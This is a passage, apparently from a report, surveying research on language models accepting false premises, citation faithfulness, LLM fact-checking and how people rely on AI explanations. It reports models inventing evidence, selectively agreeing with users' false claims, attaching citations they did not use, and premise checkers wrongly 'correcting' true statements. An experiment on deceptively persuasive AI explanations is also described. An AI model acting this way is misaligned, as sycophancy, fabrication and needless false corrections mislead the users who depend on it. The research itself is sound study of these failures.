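All six models date from 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises a later test from the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models of early 2026, responded honestly to 80.0% of false premises, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These figures don't measure progress since 2025, because Anthropic had made the test harder than earlier versions and the questions differ from those of Sathyanathan and colleagues.

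### Doubts that did not change the answer

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had first expressed doubt in its reasoning trace. The researchers describe the conclusions as confident, but they did not count how many answers kept some of the doubt. In 82% of the cases with doubt, the model made small errors while gathering evidence for the claim, and later steps built on those errors.

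In 43% of cases, the models selected supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them. The researchers call this deceptive, which may be too harsh for some responses. In half of the 240 cases, the user asked for an article or report confirming the claim, and such a request roughly calls for one-sided evidence. It is harder to excuse the models for inventing evidence, which they did in about 12% of cases, nearly all of them requests for articles or reports.

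Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training for a single correct answer encourages firm conclusions. They add that models can go back and correct faulty reasoning in mathematics or logic, but that factual questions give them weaker signals that an assumption is wrong. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

### Questions that make no sense

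BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests how models respond to nonsense questions. According to Gostev's project page, *BullshitBench v2* (2026), the benchmark has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real technical terms in ways that sound legitimate but mean nothing. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense.

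Arena, the model-ranking company where Gostev works, published these results for models available in early 2026:

| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
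| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 2% |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below Gemini 3 Pro. The chat version of GPT-5.5, which Gostev added in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Larger models did not always do better either, as DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5 but scored far lower.

An independent analysis, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, objects that the benchmark measures how bluntly a model responds as well as whether it notices the nonsense. For example, one question used the made-up legal term "fiduciary intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that this was not a standard term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this response the lowest grade, the same as if the model had noticed nothing.

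This objection explains little of the gap between developers. In a text search, only 6% of the lowest-graded responses contained explicit signs that the model had noticed the problem. On the benchmark's 0-to-2 scale, counting those responses as partial challenges would raise OpenAI's average from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. A text search can miss subtler signs, but the broader search terms used in the critique, such as "metaphor", appeared more often in failed responses than in successful ones.

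The judges also disagreed on 30% of the responses. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models an average of 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. Those higher scores would narrow Anthropic's lead, so they can't be the reason for it.

The objection about style is stronger for the results on reasoning. Arena found that reasoning lowered the scores of several model families, and suggested that training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. According to the critique, length may be part of the cause. Reasoning made Claude's responses slightly shorter and other models' responses longer, and the judges mark a response down if the answer outweighs the pushback. But changes in length account for only about 14% of the variation in score changes.

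In one of the critique's examples, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning told the user that the effect they asked about was zero. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and answered at length. According to the critique, the second response shows deeper understanding, but the judges failed it. The judges were right, because a user who read it would believe that the question made sense. The critique accepts that grading responses by what a user would take away from them is defensible.

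### The cost of suspicion

BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested models on four collections that mix sound questions with ones that contain false premises. Some methods prompted the model to answer directly. Others prompted it to look for false premises first, or listed the premises and checked each one, sometimes against retrieved documents. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises did worse on sound questions, because they "corrected" things that were true.

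To find the cause, the researchers gave models the correct list of premises and asked only whether each was true:

| Model | Subject | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search | General facts | 94% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search | Cancer | 96% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B without documents | General facts | 92% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B without documents | Cancer | 96% | 16% |

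The rejection rates are high, but a checker that called every premise false would score 100% in that column. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject premises just because they can't confirm them. Reasoning made this worse. Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer true premises with reasoning than without it in all eight comparisons, though the difference was only one premise out of 300 in the comparison on general facts with web search.

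The share of a checker's warnings that are wrong depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found false premises in about 13. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions with one premise each, and 130 of the premises are false. A checker with Gemini's rates on general facts would flag about 122 of the false premises and 206 of the true ones, so 63% of its warnings would be wrong. With the rates on cancer, about 83% would be wrong. Many questions have more than one premise, which makes a false warning more likely. If a sound question has three premises and the checker accepts each one 76% of the time, the question passes only 44% of the time.

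Wang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of question into one score. If *f* is the share of questions with false premises, and a method's average scores out of 5 are *V*<sub>F</sub> on those questions and *V*<sub>T</sub> on sound ones, its expected score is

$$f\,V_F+(1-f)\,V_T$$

Simply answering the question was the best method when *f*, the share of questions with false premises, was 0.13, but that result depends on *f*. Suppose simply answering scores 2 on questions with false premises and 4.8 on sound ones, while a method that looks for false premises scores 4 on both. At *f* = 0.13, simply answering has the higher average score, 4.4 against 4.0, but it has the lower one once *f* is above about 0.29.

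With only 100 questions sampled, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. In two earlier collections of natural questions, the share was 21% and 25%. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law, where users know less. The score also penalizes reinforcing a false belief no more than wrongly correcting a true one. If someone asks about stopping a cancer treatment, accepting a false premise could do far more harm than making an unnecessary correction. A lender could reasonably check premises about deadlines and legal rights while letting minor ones pass.

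### When a needed fact is missing

The applicant's question about missed payments contains no mistake, but the answer depends on her country. The chatbot can guess the country, ask for it or answer for each likely one. The best choice depends on how much harm wrong guesses would do. Suppose 80% of users live in the United States, a wrong answer wastes an hour of the user's time and replying to the chatbot's question takes a minute. Guessing the United States would waste an average of 12 minutes per user, so asking is much better. If 99.9% of users lived there, guessing would waste under four seconds on average, so the chatbot should answer for the United States without asking.

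Answering for both countries takes one more sentence and is even better, as long as the chatbot says which figure applies to which country. This becomes impractical when there are many possibilities. If the applicant asks whether paying off one card would get her approved, the answer depends on her balances, her income and the lender's cut-off, so the chatbot needs to ask. When nobody can supply a missing fact, such as the cut-off the lender will use next year, the chatbot should say what the answer depends on.

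Reasoning models seem less likely to abstain when a question can't be answered. Sathyanathan and colleagues cite this finding from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues. The grading that encourages guessing could also discourage clarifying questions. If a test accepts only "seven years", a model that replies "Which country?" gets no credit, even though its reply would be more useful to someone in London.

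### Whether confidence or an explanation reveals the fault

A confidence figure may assume that the question is sound. Suppose the chatbot tells the applicant that the bureau refused her loan because of missed payments, and states 90% confidence. This could mean that, if a bureau refused someone with her record, missed payments would be the reason nine times out of ten. If an answer built on a false premise is always wrong, the probability she needs is

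$$\Pr(\text{answer right})=\Pr(\text{premise true})\times\Pr(\text{answer right}\mid\text{premise true})$$

If there is a 5% chance that the bureau made the decision, the result is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The chatbot could be well calibrated on sound questions and still state 90% here. Asking it ten times may not help, because it could accept the premise every time and give consistent answers.

Explanations of the answer have the same weakness. A feature attribution might show that the words "credit bureau" strongly affected the reply, but they would also affect the reply to a sound question about credit bureaus. A counterfactual could show that replacing "bureau" with "lender" changes the answer, but not which word is correct.

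A reasoning trace is more promising, since the models expressed doubt in 57% of the failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues read. But the researchers examined only responses that supported false claims. If models express doubt about true claims just as often, doubt in a trace isn't a useful warning.

The applicant would probably learn more by starting a new conversation and asking about the premise on its own, for example, "Do credit bureaus decide whether to approve loans?" With reasoning on, the six models rejected 79% to 85% of false claims when the question was neutral, but only 30% to 63% when the user demanded a report confirming them. She would have to suspect the premise to ask about it, though, and software that checks every premise for her would raise many false alarms.

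A chatbot could instead state the premise without judging it, for example by starting with "This assumes that the credit bureau refused your loan." Neither Sathyanathan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this approach. It would work only when the user can notice the mistake, as the applicant can here because the refusal letter has the lender's name on it.

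## Checking factual claims and the sources cited for them

Even when the applicant's question is sound, the chatbot's answer may include an invented fact. Flagging low-confidence answers catches some of these errors, but mistakes the model makes every time can still have high confidence scores. A more direct check is to compare the answer with documents the model didn't write. Software can do this automatically, and many chatbots now cite web pages so that users can do it themselves.

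### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the applicant asks about her missed payments, and the chatbot replies: "In the United States, they generally stay on your credit report for seven years, and you can dispute any recorded by mistake. Paying off the debt removes them after 30 days." A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims that can be true or false separately.
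2. It searches for documents about each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. It reports a verdict on each claim, with reasons.

With invented search results, the report might look like this:

| Claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments generally stay on a US credit report for seven years | A regulator's page gives the same period | Supported |
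| You can dispute any recorded by mistake | The page explains how | Supported |
| Paying off the debt removes them after 30 days | The page doesn't mention repayment | Not enough evidence |

Each step can fail. If the software drops "In the United States" when it splits the answer, a British page that gives six years will seem to contradict a true claim. The search may miss a page that would change the third verdict to "refuted" by explaining that missed payments stay on the report even after the debt is repaid. The judge may match "30 days" on a page about how long a bureau has to investigate a dispute and wrongly count it as support for the third claim. If the checker reports only that two thirds of the answer is supported, the applicant won't know that the doubtful part is the one she was about to act on.

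### What makes a citation good

A cited source should exist and support the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues add in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) that the model should have used the source. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms this. If the model generated the answer from its training and then picked a page that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. Readers can't detect it, because a faithful citation would look the same.

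A user who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany doesn't need a faithful citation, meaning one to a source the model actually used for its answer. But a lender might want its chatbot to answer from the current lending policy. If the chatbot answers from memory and then adds a link to the policy, every citation may be correct until the policy changes, and then the answers will be wrong.

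### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write a report with citations. Software opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
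|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a link to see whether it is real will therefore learn very little about whether the claim is true. The figures for support may be somewhat too low, though. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

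The models' cited pages supported fewer of their claims when the models searched more. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, the pages supported 79% of its claims. This fell to 46% with 10 uses and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think that the models struggle to keep track of so much information. Another possible reason is that models make more detailed claims after reading more, and these are harder to support.

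In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors to their source in three open-source research agents. Each agent consists of several language models that search, take notes and write, passing text from one to the next. The researchers compared what each model wrote with what it had received. Citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in the final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit.

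The low scores had different causes. About 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were invented content, often a precise statistic attached to a page that didn't contain it. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's errors were invented content. Most were faulty citations, some of which pointed to the agent's own notes instead of a web page. An unsupported claim from MS-Agent is therefore more likely than one from TrajectoryKit to be based on something the agent read.

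Combining documents was especially error-prone. In AI-Q, 96% of extracts from single documents were accurate, but only 29% of sampled sentences in the notes that combined documents were both accurate and properly cited. Giving the final writer the original extracts instead of the notes and telling it not to use uncited information each raised support from about 65% to 70%. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing a small model 1,500 characters per source instead of 400 similarly raised support from 45% to 58%.

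Both larger studies used language models as judges. Hirsch and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators on 50 sentences, and its labels matched theirs for 76%. That is accurate enough to distinguish 59% from 7%, but not for a user to treat its label for a single sentence as final.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than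 in an earlier BBC study, and the assistants have changed again since 2025.

### Citations added after the answer

Researchers test whether a model used the source it cites by changing the sources and observing the effect. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built to cite documents, added them to other passages, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before, and 12% of the time when it was chosen at random.

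*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a control for how often it would have cited the altered passage anyway. In one case, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still available.

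This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three research agents made by training Qwen did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. Their training rewarded correct answers, whichever passage they cited. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just have been following its instruction to cite the passages, since the altered passage did contain the words. The test is good evidence that citations can depend on matching words, but weaker evidence that the answer came from memory.

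In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for memory more directly by replacing a fact, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that still gave the original fact must have remembered it. This happened in 1.2% of the clear cases for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was also higher when the false date was less plausible. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200.

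Four of the six models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. The researchers had put errors in the passages, so the answers from memory were correct but their citations were misleading. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful response, which included both the date in the passage and the one from memory and noted that the source seemed wrong.

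Abbas and colleagues also found that software for checking whether a cited passage supports an answer was no better than chance at detecting answers from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect these checks to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result. They had removed the original date from every passage, so no passage supported the answers from memory, and a good checker should have detected that. The failure suggests that the checkers were bad at comparing specific facts such as dates.

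### Language models as fact-checkers

A language model can also check claims that people make. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-point scale used by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. Standard models working from memory had macro F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, on a measure that gives each of the six ratings equal weight and is 1 for perfect performance. Reasoning barely helped. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were available online.

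When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the rating. Copying a rating is useful when someone repeats a claim that fact-checkers have already examined, but the higher score is little evidence that the models could assess a new claim. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and choosing between "false" and "mostly false" is harder than deciding whether a claim is broadly true.

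Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, examined the reasons as well as the verdicts. They used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real study, and compared the models' explanations with reviews by human experts:

| Model | Called the claim incorrect, from memory | Called it incorrect, given the full study | Right verdict with some reasoning that matched the expert's |
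|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 75% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 73% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 45% | 8% |

All three models did worse when given the study. The models may have memorized the experts' published reviews, or the studies may have made the claims look better supported than they were. A more detailed prompt raised GPT-5's score with the full study from 33% to 75%. Because every claim was false, a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%.

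Reasoning that differed from the expert's was often still sound. When the models reached the right verdict, 80% to 87% of their lines of reasoning either matched the expert's or were consistent with the study, relevant, and sufficient to justify the verdict. These figures may be too high, because the tested models also served as judges, and one of the researchers reversed some of the judges' rejections while knowing which model had written the text. Sound explanations also aren't necessarily faithful to how the model reached its verdict, since a model could remember that a claim is false and then find a genuine flaw in the study to justify its verdict.

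### Propaganda in the model and in its sources

A model may have learned false claims in training. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language published a test of how well models resist Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, it put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models and scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the models had no web search, and that some questions were neutral, some contained false assumptions and others maliciously tried to elicit misinformation. On the Soviet annexation of Estonia, for example, the three kinds might be:

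- **Neutral:** How did Estonia become part of the Soviet Union?
- **Slanted:** Why did Estonia choose to join the Soviet Union?
- **Malicious:** Write an article proving that Estonia joined willingly.

Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report, adds that propaganda-style prompts could still steer many of the models, much as insistent wording made models accept other false premises. The ranking calls for some caution because the judge was also a Claude model, although Estonian disinformation experts had validated it. The scores also depend on what those experts regard as propaganda, which is easier to settle for the events of 1940 than for a disputed interpretation of NATO's history.

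A model with web search can also pick up propaganda from the pages it finds. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a study by a NATO research centre, which asked four AI applications 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary elections and collected 18,263 answers. When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced. The figure was 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. An answer can cite such a source to criticise it, so these figures don't measure how often the answers were false. But a claim that matched an unreliable source would still pass a support check.

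Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, measured how much altered evidence harms fact-checking by language models. Given genuine evidence in English, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 80% of false claims. After Shah changed important details in many of the most relevant sentences, the model rejected only 17%. The quality scores for its explanations fell more slowly, and Shah takes this as a sign that such scores understate the harm. But the judges were scoring how well the model used the evidence it received, so a careful explanation based on altered evidence deserved a good score.

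### Missing and outdated evidence

Finding no support for a claim is different from finding that it is false. When Shah deleted 40% of the sentences, starting with the most relevant, Llama rejected only 56% of the false claims. Only "refuted" counted as correct, but if the deleted sentences were the ones that refuted a claim, "not enough evidence" was the better answer. Similarly, the regulator's page didn't mention repayment, so it gave the checker no reason to call the chatbot's claim about paying off debt false. A missing detail counts against a claim only when the source would be expected to include it, as when a fee is missing from a complete list of a lender's fees.

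Evidence can also go out of date. For example, pages written before the CFPB withdrew its circular on AI and credit decisions would still describe it as in force. For very recent events, there may be no reliable account yet, and ten news sites may all be repeating the same early report. Counting them as independent sources would make the claim look far better supported than it is. A checker should give the date of its evidence and trace reports to their origin where it can. If they all rest on one unconfirmed report, the verdict should be "not enough evidence".

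## What people do with explanations and confidence

Explanations, confidence figures and citations improve decisions only if people use them well. For example, a loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting right advice.

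Suppose the officer reviews 100 recommendations without explanations and another 100 with them. In each batch, 75 are right. The first number in each cell is for the batch without explanations and the second is for the batch with them:

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Appropriate: 60 → 68 | Underreliance: 15 → 7 |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Overreliance: 15 → 20 | Appropriate: 10 → 5 |

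Her good decisions rise from 70 to 73, so someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations improved her judgement. But she catches half as many errors as before. She makes more good decisions only because she accepts more recommendations and most of them are right. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have made 75 good decisions. With a model that was right only half the time, the same change in her habits would lower her good decisions from 60 to about 55.

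Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether sellers' asking prices for used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, people's accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, but even the most accurate of the four groups made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

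*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to grading each act of reliance by its outcome. Two applicants with identical files could get the same recommendation, yet one might repay and the other default. The table would count accepting the advice as appropriate for the first and as overreliance for the second. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the officer follows the model when she should expect it to do better than she would. This is a good objection for loans, but most of the experiments below used questions with known answers.

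### Persuasion without better judgement

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting reasons, some with links to sources, and some with both:

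| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and less inclined to investigate. When a wrong answer came without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

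Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence in an answer without helping them judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' answers and estimate the probability that each was right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see. In a second experiment, long explanations made people more confident than short ones did. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

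An experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had the students solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them an AI system's answer, and then its explanation:

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
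| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer helped, while the explanation only made the students more confident. The sample is small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Explanations can do more harm when someone designs them to mislead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, ran an experiment with 1,192 people, about half of whom judged news headlines. When an AI system labelled a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and a misleading explanation written by GPT-3 added another 0.32. When the system labelled a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

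People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected against misleading explanations. Misleading explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. For example, a television network's support for a politician does not show that the network plans to expand. The researchers selected the explanations for quality, so ordinary model errors might persuade people less.

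### When checking is cheaper than solving the problem

The explanations in these experiments often made an answer sound better without making it easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so overreliance is partly a choice. If an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, accepting a wrong one costs *L*, and a check that always finds the error costs *c*, then checking is worthwhile when

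$$c<p\times L$$

Suppose the loan officer thinks a recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take her 40 minutes to fix. If she accepts it unchecked, she can expect to spend 10 minutes on average fixing mistakes. She should do a two-minute check, but a half-hour check would take more time than it saves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. An AI system proposed an answer and could explain it by highlighting a path. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, because following the highlighted path was much easier than solving the maze. Overreliance rose when the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, and fell when they paid a bonus for correct answers.

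Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They surveyed 29 experimental results, mostly with feature attributions. In five cases they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, showing just the AI's answer and confidence had worked too. These results support the theory less strongly than they appear to, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

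By this argument, a faithful explanation may be of little use for a single decision. If an attribution correctly shows that debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.25, the loan officer can't tell from it whether the applicant will repay. But if the explanation includes the claim that the applicant missed a payment in March, the officer can check the payment records, whether or not the missed payment influenced the model. Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to know how the model will treat other applicants or whether it is biased.

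Easier checking may also explain why sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Theta gave no explanation, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click, though the people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate, so the benefit could be smaller with the unsupported citations that many research agents produce.

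A visible contradiction is even easier to check. Theta's explanation for Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, followed by populations of 213 million and 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. All the contradictory explanations came from just three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions.

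Explanations did help when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students logic questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that 60% of those answers were right:

| Students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
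| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

This looks like better judgement, because the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Readers can compare a written argument with the question, but they first have to match a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle to the picture. However, the two studies also used different models and explanations, and each group in the logic study had only 20 students. The weaker result for the experts' explanations suggests that the quality of an explanation matters as well as the type of task.

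Specific evidence also seemed to help experienced trivia players. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 of them in live tournaments. Each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice. Teams switched answers appropriately 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues in the question. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the difference may be due to better answers from the systems that cited clues.

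The players' preferences only partly matched the signs of a good answer. They tended to choose explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question's, but coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

### Confidence figures, hedges and warnings

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to that confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

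But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, and a warning that option A is doubtful doesn't show which of the other three is right. A loan officer could respond to the same doubt by asking for another document, so matching the wording to the model's confidence might help her more.

The usefulness of confidence figures also depends on the model's calibration. In Cohen and colleagues' logic study, ChatGPT-5 often gave high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why showing the probabilities did not improve accuracy. When the trivia teams based a decision mainly on the AI systems' confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. A score of 90% from one system may not mean the same as 90% from another, so choosing the answer with the higher score can be a poor way to settle a disagreement.

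*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain parts of the reply, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. One of its tasks asked people to estimate a number before and after seeing a model's estimate. Researchers can measure how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

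Someone who starts at 100, sees a model's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. With the disclaimer or the highlighting, fewer people had a weight near 1, which means adopting the model's estimate almost completely. This could be good or bad, depending on whether the model was right. According to the paper, results from one task may not apply to another.

General warnings are easy for companies to add but seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, and improved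 how people relied on it in three kinds of task. For example, a lender might tell its staff that the model often misreads the income of self-employed applicants, so that they know which files to check.

### Why clarifying questions can reduce checking

Asking the applicant which country she lives in would help a chatbot answer correctly about missed payments, but it may also make her less likely to check the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people who used a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

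| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

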